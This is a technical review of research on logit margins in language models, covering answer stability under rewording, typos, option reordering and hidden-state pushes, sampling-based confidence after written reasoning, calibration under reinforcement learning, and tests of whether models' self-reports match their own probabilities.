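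The direction of movement also matters, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with sensor readings. For 72 reworded MMLU questions that the model got wrong, Hu and colleagues moved the hidden state at layer 54 halfway back to its position for the original wording. This restored the right answer in 51.4% of cases, while random movements of the same length did so in 2.8%.

### One margin for all six rewrites

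A question's original margin can't show which rewrite will change the answer, because it is measured before any rewrite and is the same for all of them. Suppose the margin is 2, and six rewrites change it by +0.4, −0.3, −0.9, −1.1, −1.6 and −2.7. Only the last one changes the answer, because it brings the margin below zero.

In the MMLU test, Qwen answered 399 questions correctly at first. It still answered 306 of them correctly under all six rewrites, got 92 wrong under some rewrites but not others, and got one wrong under all six. It got those 92 wrong under two of the six rewrites on average, so most rewrites left the answer correct even on questions known to be fragile.

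For these 92 questions, Hu and colleagues paired each failed rewrite with each successful rewrite of the same question, which gave 625 pairs. The margin is tied in every pair, so it scores exactly 0.5. Displacement was larger for the failed rewrite in 68.0% of pairs, and growth was larger in 77.8%. A combination of the two identified the failed rewrite in 81.4% of pairs, compared with 62.1% for the type of rewrite alone.

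The overall AUROC does not reveal this limitation. It is the average of six AUROCs, one for each type of rewrite, and each question has only one rewrite of each type, so every comparison is between two different questions. The AUROC of 0.869 therefore measures how well the margin separates fragile questions from robust ones, not how accurately it predicts whether a particular rewording will change the answer.

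Ranking questions by margin is enough for a developer who wants to know which answers to double-check. But a developer choosing between two wordings of a prompt has to run both, because the margin of a third wording doesn't help with that choice.

### New questions and new option orders

The ReClor results are encouraging for the margin but include only 15 failures. The margin's AUROC was 0.956, compared with 0.926 for the three-part formula that had beaten it on MMLU. With so few failures, a rough 95% interval for the margin's AUROC runs from about 0.88 to 1, so the difference may be chance. Hu and colleagues then raised the formula's AUROC to 0.978 by replacing growth with the displacement at the end of the chosen layers. They made this change for Qwen after seeing the first result, which makes the improved score weaker evidence.

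The ranking carried over to ReClor, but the predicted rates did not. The formula predicted that 10.0% of the rewrites would fail, four times the actual 2.5%. A band table has the same problem, since a margin below 1 might mean a 20% chance of failure with one set of rewrites and 5% with another. Cut-offs based on rank, such as "check the narrowest tenth of margins", are therefore safer to reuse than estimated probabilities of a change.

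Hu and colleagues then tested whether a damaging rewrite stays damaging when the answer options are reordered. They rewrote ReClor questions they had not used before and presented each rewrite with its options in all four cyclic orders. They kept only questions whose original wording Qwen answered correctly in every order. This left 538 rewrites, and Qwen answered 32 of them incorrectly in at least one order.

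| Orders in which the rewrite failed | Rewrites |
|---|---|
| One | 28 |
| Two | 3 |
| Three | 1 |
| All four | 0 |

Almost all the failures therefore came from a particular combination of question, wording and option order, rather than from the rewrite alone. Position bias may explain this, because the option order changes the margin even before any rewriting. If a rewrite reduces the correct option's lead by 1.5, the answer will change in an order where the margin was 1 but not in one where it was 3. To test this explanation, one could compare the original margins across the four orders and check whether the failure occurred in the order with the smallest margin.

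For predicting failures, the margin in the order that the user's prompt contains is therefore more relevant than an average over orders.

### Missing accents and typing errors

Rewrites by researchers or other models may not resemble what real users write. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead imitated three habits of people typing in French: leaving out apostrophes ("dun" for "d'un"), leaving out accents ("divise" for "divisé"), and hitting a neighbouring key. They made a light and a heavy version of each of 4,200 questions from seven kinds of task. The heavy version kept all the light version's edits and added at least one more, changing up to about 5% of words for apostrophes and 10% for accents and typing errors.

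They gave these to six Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they sorted the questions it originally got right into quarters by probability margin and counted how many answers became wrong.

In all six models, the quarter of answers with the narrowest margins changed most often, with both light and heavy edits, and the rate rose with the number of edits. The rates were much lower in the other three quarters, although for Gemma-3-4B the second quarter also had a noticeable share. Because each model's quarters depend on its own margins, the pattern doesn't give a cut-off that holds across models.

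Overall accuracy fell only slightly. Heavy edits lowered it by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points, although typing errors alone lowered it by up to 4.0 points. From accuracy alone, these models would appear almost unaffected by such errors. The results by quarter show that the damage was mainly to answers that were already close to a tie.

Yu and colleagues also show why the margin should come from the original input: the same probability can correspond to a different accuracy once the input contains errors. When Qwen3-14B gave an answer between 40% and 50% probability, it was right 50.9% of the time on the original questions but only 33.6% of the time on heavily edited ones, where its average confidence in that range was still about 46%.

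The results on temperature scaling illustrate the difference between calibration and stability. Fitting a temperature for each model on 840 separate questions without errors lowered the ECE on the edited questions for all six models, for example from 0.166 to 0.031 for Gemma-3-27B with heavy edits. Accuracy stayed the same, as it always does with a single temperature. Correcting the spelling before asking the question did raise accuracy, by 0.2 to 0.9 points on the heavily edited versions.

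### Pushing the hidden state directly

Researchers can't fully control how edits to text change the hidden state, so Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) changed the state directly in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to run a committee of five agents that discussed health policy for 20 rounds, with the model always choosing the top-scored token. At selected tokens, they added a vector to the hidden state near the end of the network, ranging in length from zero to the full length of the state. They then checked whether any of the next ten tokens differed from the original transcript.

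Of the 5,120 runs at positions with narrow margins, 604 branched into different text, compared with none of the 2,560 runs at positions with wide margins. One run in eight was a control with a push of zero, and none of those branched. Excluding these controls, the rate at narrow margins was 13.5%.

The number of runs makes this result look more conclusive than it is. The runs came from five moments in the discussion, with two narrow-margin tokens and one wide-margin token at each, so they compare ten narrow-margin positions with five wide-margin ones, each tested with hundreds of pushes. Follow-up tests on other tokens, five more policy topics and a smaller model found the same pattern, which is better evidence than the number of runs in the first test.

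The direction of the push mattered here too. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai computed the direction that shrinks the gap between the top two tokens fastest. Pushing that way changed the text in 43.3% of runs, while pushing the opposite way changed it in 2.5%. They describe the raw margin as a useful warning signal but caution that it is not a calibrated distance to the boundary in the model's internal space.

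A changed token also doesn't necessarily change the decision. The committee was allowed to continue after 15 of the branches at narrow margins. The wording stayed different in all 15, but only four led to a change in the committee's preferences or decision, and three ended with a different final decision. These branches were selected for study, so the proportions don't estimate how often this happens in general. But the results show that a margin at one token of a long text can predict a change in wording that doesn't affect the outcome.

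### When a wide margin fails

None of the studies shows that a wide margin guarantees a stable answer, and the AUROCs that Hu and colleagues report imply some exceptions. An AUROC of 0.869 means that when a failed rewrite is compared with a successful one of the same type, the failed rewrite comes from the question with the wider margin about 13% of the time, counting ties as half. For Gemma, the figure is about 21%.

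Shimao and Khern-am-nuai also found a few exceptions. On the additional policy topics, 3 of 1,820 runs at wide margins branched, all at one moment in the discussion and with the largest push. When they gave the agents neutral names, 3 of 1,092 did. These rates are very low for a push as large as the hidden state itself, but most of the pushes were not aimed at a rival token.

A targeted change can shift the margin far more. In one control, Hu and colleagues relabelled a question's options so that the correct answer moved from D to B. Qwen chose B with a margin of 5.75, or odds of about 310 to 1. The researchers then adjusted the output of one late attention layer, using a correction computed for the old labelling. The margin fell to −0.50 and the answer went back to D. The original margin did not indicate that changing a single layer could lower it by more than 6.

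The equivalent in text would be an edit that pushes the model toward a particular rival answer, such as a false claim by the user or a planted hint. The rewrites and typing errors in these studies aren't designed to favour any option. If a margin stays wide under them, that is evidence that the answer is stable against careless changes, but not against deliberate attempts to change it.

### Which answers the studies leave out

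Hu et al. and Yu et al. both count only answers that go from right to wrong. This suits someone who cares about lost accuracy, but it leaves out changes to answers that were already wrong. It can also make the edits look more harmful than they are.

In the test of number formats, for example, Qwen2.5-3B solved 27 of 100 GSM8K problems in bfloat16 and 28 in float16. Nine problems were right only in bfloat16 and ten only in float16. A study that followed only the problems solved in bfloat16 would report nine failures out of 27 and miss the ten gains. Rounding changed answers in both directions without making the model worse at mathematics.

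A test of stability has to record every change in the answer, whether or not the answers are correct. Ok and colleagues came closer to this in their test of option orders, because they also found the link between narrow gaps and changed answers on questions that the model got wrong in every order. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues report a similar check for rewording or typing errors.

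The evidence is also recent. The study of number formats went through public peer review, but the other three studies are preprints. Hu and colleagues label which analyses they planned in advance and which they devised afterwards, and they report several that failed. This makes their work easier to trust than the number of separate experiments might suggest, but nobody has repeated it independently.

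None of the four studies compares a base model with its tuned version under the same changes. The closest result comes from the study of number formats, where models trained for written reasoning gave identical replies 10 to 15 percentage points less often than instruction-tuned models of similar size. Both groups had already gone through further training, so the result doesn't show the effect of turning a base model into a chat model.

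Applying the procedure at the start of this section to both the base and tuned models, with the same questions and rewrites, would fill the gap. The bands should contain equal numbers of questions, as in the French study, because a raw margin of 3 may be wide for the base model and narrow for the tuned one. If tuning has only multiplied all the logits by the same factor, each question will be in the same band for both models and the change rates will match. If the tuned model's answers change less often within the same bands, tuning has made them more stable as well as more confident.

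## When the answer follows written reasoning

Most of the tests above measure the logits before the answer is settled. If the model writes out a solution first, that solution has usually settled the answer by the time the model reaches the answer token, as in Bahuguna's repeated runs. The margin at that token then measures how well the token agrees with the text before it, and is weak evidence of whether the model could have reached another answer.

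### A wide margin on both sides

Suppose we sample 100 solutions to one question, and 70 end in A and 30 in B (these figures are invented). Each solution states its result before giving the answer letter, so the model assigns the matching letter a probability of 0.999. The margin is then at least ln(0.999 / 0.001) = 6.9, or odds of about 1,000 to 1, in favour of A in 70 solutions and B in the other 30. Across the samples, the log-odds of A against B are only ln(70 / 30) = 0.85, or odds of about 2.3 to 1.

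If r stands for a written solution, the overall probability of A is

P(A | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(A | question, r),

where the sum runs over all possible solutions. The final-token margin comes from the last factor, for the one solution that the model happened to write. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the other factor.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines a quantity that makes this easier to see, the probability that the model will end on its most likely answer given the question and the text so far. In the example, this probability starts at 0.70. In 70 of the runs it rises close to 1 by the last token, and in the other 30 it falls close to 0. No temperature can recover the 0.70 from the final margin, because a question whose solutions split 99 to 1 could have the same margin of 6.9.

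Measuring the margin earlier, where the answer first appears in the reasoning, probably doesn't help. *TERMINATOR* (2026) lined up many reasoning texts at that point and found a consistent spike in token confidence. Token confidence, the average of −ln p over the 20 most probable tokens, is high when one token has almost all the probability.

In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) compared confidence scores based on the answer tokens alone with scores averaged over the whole text, using five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of mathematical word problems. The whole-text scores had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) for every model on every set, although some confidence intervals overlap. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) likewise found only a low correlation between confidence in the final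 answer tokens and accuracy.

The final token's probabilities can still reveal some uncertainty if the model is disturbed. Ma, Schell and colleagues kept each solution fixed and measured the answer probabilities over repeated passes, randomly switching off parts of the network each time. The probabilities varied even when the answer stayed the same, and this variation captured uncertainty that the written answer didn't show. But because the solution is fixed, the method can't detect that a different solution would have led to B.

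### Ties between whole texts

*Decision Potential Surface* defines the boundary in terms of complete outputs instead of single tokens. A prompt is on the boundary if two whole texts tie as the model's most probable output. There are too many possible texts to find the top two by checking them all. Qwen3 8B, for example, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and can write outputs up to 32,768 tokens long, which allows more than 10^169,000 different texts.

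The paper therefore draws K texts from the model and compares the two most probable texts in the sample. Its measure, the decision potential, is the square of the difference between their log-probabilities, so a potential of 64 means a margin of 8. The estimate is exact if the sample contains the model's two most probable texts. About 3.7 / p draws are enough for a 95% chance of this, where p is the probability of the less likely of the two, so a p of 0.5% requires about 740 draws. But a 500-token solution whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 10⁻²³, and the same chance would then require about 3 × 10²³ draws.

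A second bound shrinks with the square root of K, but it requires that the true gap between the top two texts be no larger than the spread of log-probabilities in the sample, and that the most probable text be likely to appear in the sample. Even when both hold, with a spread of 50 and 2,500 draws, the bound allows an error of 148 in the potential, which is more than the entire potential for a margin of 10. For long texts, the paper suggests going back to single tokens given the text so far, but the single-token margin saturates after written reasoning.

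The experiments compared estimates from smaller samples with estimates from 20,000 draws, mainly on Llama 3.2 1B. The estimates settled quickly, and with 10,000 draws the error was below 64 with 90% confidence. That error is still large near a tie, where an estimated potential of zero could correspond to a margin of 8, or odds of about 3,000 to 1. The 20,000 draws are also a sample, taken with a top-p cut-off of 0.9, so matching them doesn't prove that an estimate is close to the true value.

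A worse problem for readers who care about answers is that two texts can be equally likely because they differ only by a comma. *Decision Potential Surface* uses a set of harmful requests to compare models before and after alignment training. The potentials became lower and flatter, which the paper interprets as a broad preference for refusing. But a low potential could mean that two differently worded refusals are about equally likely, or that a refusal and a harmful reply are. The potential measures the distance between answers only if one first adds up the probabilities of all the texts that give the same answer.

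### Counting the final answers

Sampling does this addition automatically. One draws solutions at the temperature used in the application and estimates the log-odds from the counts of the final answers, as when a provider returns no log-probabilities. If the top two counts are n₁ and n₂, the standard error of the log-odds is roughly

√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

| Solutions | Split | Log-odds | 95% interval |
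|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 to 5 | 0.79 | −0.27 to 1.85 |
| 100 | 70 to 30 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.28 |
| 1,000 | 700 to 300 | 0.85 | 0.71 to 0.98 |

With 16 solutions, the interval includes zero, so it is uncertain even which answer leads. With 100, A is clearly ahead, but the true odds could be anywhere between 1.5 to 1 and 3.6 to 1. If all 100 agree, the log-odds are probably above 3.5.

Applying a temperature at each step can change which answer is most likely, as an earlier example showed. Samplers apply it at each step because applying it to whole outputs would require a sum over every possible text, as Mattei and Loureiro point out. Their two-token toy model can be turned into a question that can be solved by two methods. The model picks method 1 with probability 51%, and method 1 gives A 51% of the time. Otherwise it picks method 2, which gives B 99% of the time.

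| Solution | Probability |
|---|---|
| Method 1, then A | 26.0% |
| Method 1, then B | 25.0% |
| Method 2, then A | 0.5% |
| Method 2, then B | 48.5% |

At temperature 1, 73.5% of the samples end in B, and so does the most probable whole text. Yet greedy decoding picks method 1 and then A. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 reduces the log-odds of B over A from 1.02 to 0.58, whereas dividing 1.02 by the temperature would give 10.2. Below a temperature of about 0.045, A is more probable than B. A margin estimated from samples at temperature 1 can therefore have the wrong sign for a system that decodes greedily.

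The main drawback of sampling many solutions is the computation it takes. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 16 solutions per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. On 200 competition problems, the average solution took 3,761 tokens, so 100 solutions to one question would take about 376,000. The model reached the 8,192-token limit before finishing 17.7% of those solutions. Unfinished solutions should count as a separate outcome, because excluding them would inflate the share of each finished answer.

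The log-odds also don't show which answer is right. At least one of the 16 solutions was right for 98.0% of Mallappa's 300 grade-school problems, but the majority answer was right for only 91.0%.

### Looking for the weakest point

Another option is to take the smallest margin anywhere in the text, since a different token there might have started a different solution. This needs only one run, but nearly every long text contains a near-tie. *Vega-Fafnir* found exact ties at 1.5% of positions in generated text. At that rate, a solution of 3,761 tokens would contain about 56, and the smallest margin would be zero for almost every question.

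Averaging over a window avoids this but makes the score depend on length. DeepConf averages token confidence over 2,048 tokens at a time and scores each solution by its lowest average. Mallappa tested whether it scored right solutions higher than wrong solutions to the same problem.

| Score | AUROC, competition problems | AUROC, grade-school problems |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
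| Length alone, shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest average, with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Once Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score was no better than guessing. A longer text gives the average more chances to drift down. Within single solutions to the competition problems, the lowest average fell by 0.74 as the text grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. Shuffling the tokens' confidence values, which removes slow drifts, reduced that drop to 0.15.

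Whole-text average confidence also stopped being useful once Mallappa removed the effect of length. This seems to conflict with the result from Ma, Schell and colleagues, but they compared solutions across questions, while Mallappa compared solutions to the same question. Whole-text confidence may mostly reflect how hard a question is.

Mallappa's study covers one small model, measures token confidence instead of the gap between the top two tokens, and tests correctness instead of changed answers. Still, it shows that any minimum over a text needs to be checked against the text's length. A more basic limitation is that a near-tie may be between two wordings of the same step, as with the low-margin branch points in the committee experiment. Checking this requires continuing from both tokens to the end, which means going back to sampling solutions.

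### Forcing the answer first

One can also place "Answer:" straight after the question and measure the margin between the options before the model writes any reasoning. This again needs only one run, and the margin isn't saturated. But the margin is for an answer given without reasoning, which the model doesn't give in normal use. On a problem that takes several steps, that answer may be little more than a guess, and the leading option may change once the model has worked through the steps.

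Nakkiran and colleagues offer indirect evidence on how well a model can predict its own answers before reasoning. They trained small LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5 base models to produce, from the question alone, the same distribution of final answers as the full model gave when responding with one word, a full sentence or written reasoning. Calibration was worse where the adapters had more trouble matching the distribution. They argue that on hard mathematics a model usually can't predict its final answer until it has finished reasoning. If so, a forced margin is a poor substitute for the sampled log-odds on such problems, though it may do well on simple recall questions.

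| Measure | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Final-token margin | One solution | Every other solution |
| Sampled log-odds | About 100 solutions | Differences among very stable answers |
| Smallest margin in the text | One solution | Whether another token would change the answer |
| Forced margin | One token | Everything that the reasoning changes |

Of the four, only the sampled log-odds measure how close the final answer is to a tie when the model reasons as usual. A measure that takes less compute could still be good enough for ranking questions, and one can test that without an answer key by comparing it with the sampled log-odds on a few hundred questions.

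### Calibration over meanings

Sampled answers can also be used to test calibration when answers are free text. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 replies per question at temperature 1 and grouped replies with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that group was right.

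They ran over 650 such evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated, whatever their size. Many tuned models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the DPO-trained version was much worse calibrated than the version with only instruction tuning, which was closer to the base model. This suggests that preference training contributes more to poor calibration than the 2023 experiments with LLaMA indicated.

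Written reasoning worsened the calibration of even base models, which became underconfident on mathematics. Their most common answer to a grade-school problem was almost always right, even when its share of the samples was well below 100%. With the 70–30 split in the earlier example, the more common answer might therefore be right close to 100% of the time. Tuned models that wrote out their reasoning were also underconfident on the grade-school problems, but they were overconfident on the harder set.

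Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the training loss. If a base model gave its top answer 70% of the probability but was right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from every wording of that answer. Training should find such an easy improvement, provided that the model can predict from the question how its answers will be distributed. It can't do this when it writes out its reasoning before answering. The paper proves that perfect calibration is equivalent to having no such improvement left, but it gives only partial proofs that training reaches that point.

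### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Developers often train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not. In GRPO, a common version of this training, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and each solution's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 6 of 8 solutions are right, each right one scores 0.58 and each wrong one scores −1.73. Training then makes the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable, which raises the sampled log-odds of the right answer. If all 8 are wrong, every score is zero, so training on a problem the model always fails does not lower its confidence.

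In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics, with its thinking mode off, and separately on programming. They computed confidence from the response's token probabilities. Besides the ECE, they report a "positive calibration error", which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

| Test | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | Positive error | AUROC |
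|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Before | 27.5% | 0.461 | 0.431 | 0.750 |
| | After | 42.5% | 0.370 | 0.505 | 0.736 |
| Average of five mathematics tests | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| | After | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | Before | 22.8% | 0.482 | 0.478 | 0.634 |
| | After | 32.0% | 0.393 | 0.522 | 0.693 |

Their conclusion that the training makes models excessively confident depends on the positive error, which rose everywhere. Average confidence also rose during the mathematics training, from about 0.88 to above 0.98, but accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more, by 15 points, and the ECE fell in all three rows of the table.

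By the formula in the paper, the positive error can never exceed the ECE, yet it does in most rows of the table. The reported values may instead be averages over the overconfident answers only. In that case, the rise means those answers became more overconfident, though there may have been fewer of them. The confidence of 0.88 doesn't fit the table either, because with an accuracy of 27.5% it would imply an ECE of at least 0.605. It probably comes from other answers or another way of averaging.

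Without a term that rewards variety, a model gets the highest reward by putting all its probability on the right final answer, in whatever wording. Ma, Wen and colleagues also argue that the best possible policy in this case puts all its probability on one correct solution. That is only one optimum, because a model that divides its probability among ten correct solutions gets the same reward.

Adding a calibration penalty to the reward can lower accuracy. When models also had to state their confidence, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 32.8% with the method from *Beyond Binary Rewards* and 40.0% with ordinary GRPO. Ma, Wen and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. If a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident in its right solutions, a training step that makes those solutions more probable also raises its average confidence, which the calibration penalty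 is meant to reduce.

Their fix, DCPO, trains correctness and confidence separately. The model writes its solution, then a marker, then a number for its confidence. The reward for correctness affects only the solution tokens, and a separate reward affects only the confidence tokens. The target confidence is a weighted average of the group's accuracy and the solution's own result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. With equal weights and 6 of 8 solutions right, the target is 0.875 for a right solution and 0.375 for a wrong one.

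Across the five mathematics tests, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy, about the same as GRPO, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128. GRPO's ECE was 0.248 for token probabilities and 0.372 for stated confidence. Using only the group's accuracy as the target raised DCPO's ECE to 0.209, so including the solution's own result improved calibration. These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model.

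DCPO corrects the confidence score that the model writes after its answer. It applies no calibration reward to the solution or the answer token, so the final-token margin stays as saturated as before, and estimating the log-odds still requires sampling repeated solutions.

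## Testing a model's reports about itself

DCPO grades a model's stated confidence against an answer key. A statement such as "I would choose nitrogen over oxygen" is about the model's own preference, so it has to be checked against the logits instead. A philosophical argument suggests that such statements will be least trustworthy when the two options are almost tied.

### The margin-for-error principle

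In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that people can be in a mental state without being able to know that they are in it. His argument relies on a margin-for-error principle, under which someone knows that a condition holds only if it also holds in sufficiently similar cases. For example, a person judging by eye can know that a 666-inch tree is not 60 inches tall, but cannot know that it is not 665 inches tall.

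Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, applies the principle to a person who wakes up freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning, she attends closely to whether she feels cold. Consider four claims:

1. At dawn, she feels cold.
2. At noon, she doesn't.
3. Whenever she feels cold, she knows it.
4. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.

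Claims 3 and 4 together imply that if she feels cold at one millisecond, she also feels cold at the next. She would then still feel cold at noon, which contradicts claim 2. The first two claims are true by the setup of the story, so claim 3 or claim 4 must be false. Williamson keeps claim 4, which is the margin-for-error principle applied to this case, and rejects claim 3. He concludes that in her last millisecond of feeling cold, she does not know that she feels cold.

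The principle needs a standard for which cases are similar enough, and Williamson doesn't provide an independent one. As Srinivasan acknowledges, judgements about similarity depend partly on judgements about what people know, so an opponent can always reply that two neighbouring moments are too different. A test therefore needs a measure of closeness that doesn't depend on anyone's views about knowledge.

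### Beliefs that follow the state exactly

The usual argument for claim 4 is that knowledge has to be safe, meaning that the person doesn't hold the same belief falsely in a similar case. Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, objects that if the woman stops believing she feels cold exactly when she stops feeling cold, she never has a false belief, so safety gives no reason to deny that she knew all along. This could happen if the feeling and the belief about it are constitutively connected, so that being in one state is partly a matter of being in the other.

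Williamson also has a version based on confidence, in which a belief isn't knowledge if the person would be almost as confident in a similar case where it is false. Berker replies with an example that measures felt cold in an imaginary unit, the freezon. The woman's feeling falls steadily from 50 freezons to −50, and her confidence falls with it, dropping below the level needed for belief just as she stops feeling cold. Her beliefs seem as reliable as they could be, yet under the confidence version she lacks knowledge near the boundary. Berker compares her to a warning light that turns red above a set temperature, which we would call reliable even if its colour changed gradually.

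Srinivasan defends Williamson with a premise about how people form beliefs. Someone who believes that a jar of 1,000 marbles contains a lot of marbles is disposed to believe the same about a jar of 999. The woman may stop believing at the right moment, but she could easily have gone on believing a moment longer, and that possible error makes her belief unsafe.

If a constitutive connection rules out even that possible error, Srinivasan bases her argument on confidence instead. In one of her examples, an observer needs 70% confidence to believe something. She is 70% confident that a row of real barns is a row of barns, and 69% confident about a row of fakes behind it, so she doesn't believe that one. All her beliefs are true, but it seems odd to say that she knows the first row is real. The dispute isn't settled. De Rizzo (2025) argues in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* that the constitutive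 objection returns when the state is itself a belief, because a belief may consist in a degree of confidence.

Srinivasan's premise is empirical. She accepts that a creature could always know when it felt cold if its confidence jumped from 0% to 80% exactly at the boundary between not feeling cold and feeling cold. She claims that humans aren't like that, and experiments could test a similar question about language models.

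### A test with logits

A suitable state is "the model favours A over B", where favouring A means only that A has the higher logit for a given prompt. Its boundary is a logit margin of zero. The test has five steps:

1. Collect two-option questions, many of them with narrow margins. Questions without a right answer are best, because general knowledge won't reveal the model's choice.
2. Read each question's margin m, and estimate its perturbation-scaled margin m/s, which is m divided by the standard deviation of its changes under rewording.
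3. In a new conversation, ask the model which option it would choose. Do this with the options in both orders.
4. Count the report as accurate if it names the option that led in step 2.
5. Plot the share of accurate reports against m/s.

The new conversation matters because a model that has already written "A" can report that it chose A just by reading the text. The test itself would then create the kind of link between state and report that Berker describes.

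Even in a new conversation, the model may produce its report by answering the question again. If the report prompt shifts the margin with the same standard deviation s as the rewordings, the normal model used earlier gives a probability of Φ(m/s) that the second answer matches the first. This is 50% at a tie, 69% at m/s = 0.5, 84% at 1 and 98% at 2. The curve can therefore rise even if the model has no special self-knowledge. To measure this baseline, one can add a control that asks the original question again in the wording and layout of the report prompt.

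### Twenty-one models and their near twins

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compares models' stated judgements about sentences with the probabilities they assign to those sentences. The study tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. The direct measurement was the difference in log-probability between the two sentences. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, or whether a sentence was acceptable, and computed the log-odds of its two possible replies. When a question included both sentences, they averaged the results over the two orders. They put "My answer is" before the reply to avoid the first-token problem.

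A model's judgements could match its own probabilities just because all competent models prefer the same sentences. Song, Mahowald and Hu therefore correlated each model's judgements with the probabilities measured directly from every model, including itself. Some of the models were near twins, such as copies of OLMo 2 trained from different random starting points. If a model has privileged access to its own state, its judgements should correlate more strongly with its own probabilities than with a near twin's. They also dropped sentence pairs on which nearly all models and methods agreed, which left 294 of 1,048 pairs.

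Both methods identified the grammatical sentence well, so the models could do the task. But the correlation between a model's judgements and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and it was no higher than expected from the similarity between models. The result was the same when models chose between two next words, including in nonsense sentences and random word sequences, where neither word is correct.

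This is good evidence that a model's prompted judgements about language draw on something other than the probabilities it uses to generate text. It is weaker evidence about self-reports, since the prompts are about English rather than what the model itself would write. The models date from 2024, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial ones might do better. Their main analysis also pools narrow and wide margins, so it doesn't show whether judgements get worse when the margin is narrow.

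Whether a comparison with a near twin can detect anything also depends on the margin. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new prompt shifts a model's margin with a standard deviation of 0.5, while its twin's margin on the same question differs from the model's with a standard deviation of 2. The table shows how often each model would name the option that originally led if both simply answered the question.

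| Original margin | Same model, new prompt | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58% | 52% |
| 1 | 98% | 69% |
| 6 | 100% | 99.9% |

At a margin of 6, the twin is almost always right, so self-access can add almost nothing. At a margin of 0.1, the model and its twin are both close to guessing. Self-access can therefore give a large advantage only at intermediate margins, and an average over all questions could hide it.

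### Later evidence on reports and margins

No published study seems to have plotted the accuracy of self-reports against a perturbation-scaled margin. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) came closest in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. They had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that accepts images judge which of two patches had higher contrast, then decide whether to commit to its answer or abstain. They told it to abstain unless the answer had at least a 60% chance of being right.

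The model abstained on 87.7% of trials, mostly those with narrow margins. The answers it committed to were right 99.95% of the time, compared with 92.2% for all answers. The size of the margin predicted abstention better than the difference in contrast did (AUROC 0.840 versus 0.796). To separate the effect of the margin from that of difficulty, Kumaran and colleagues generated many images with the same contrast difference but different noise and positions. Among images of equal difficulty, the model was still more likely to withhold answers with narrower margins.

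They conclude that the model acted almost exactly as a simple cut-off on the margin would, because the two agreed on 91.6% of trials. But two unrelated policies that each abstain 87.7% of the time would agree on about 78% by chance. The model's cut-off was also too high, since 91.2% of the answers it withheld were right, far above the 60% in its instructions. Its decisions to abstain therefore ranked its answers fairly well but were a poor guide to how likely each one was to be right. These decisions also concern whether an answer is correct, not which option leads, so they don't test the prediction directly.

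*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results for self-knowledge. Without written reasoning, models predicted properties of their own output better than other models did (p = 0.02). However, the other models weren't very similar to the ones whose output they predicted, so the comparison has the weakness that Song, Mahowald and Hu pointed out earlier.

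One experiment by Naphade and colleagues has a more useful control, the model's immediate answers. GPT-5.2 predicted which action it would choose after reasoning about an ethical dilemma, and its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. But asking for a prediction may have prompted a more careful answer. In a smaller Qwen model, they found that this kind of prompt spread the model's attention over more of the text, which they suggest leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma.

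### Three confounds

Easy questions tend to have wide margins, and anyone can predict the answers. If reports are accurate on the atmosphere question and inaccurate on obscure ones, the curve may only show which questions are easy. Researchers should therefore plot the accuracy of the twin's predictions on the same graph. They should also compare questions of equal difficulty, as Kumaran and colleagues did with images.

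Another control is a classifier given only the question. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment in which models learned to label how strongly a remembered fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, outweighed a false claim in the prompt, such as Rome being the capital. In one test, Llama 3 70B got 46% of the labels right, while a simple classifier got 49%. The classifier was given only the model's input vectors for the two competing names, with none of its later processing. The labels can therefore be predicted about this accurately without access to the model's internal state, although the test isn't a fair comparison of ability because the classifier could learn from up to 450 examples and the model was given only 30.

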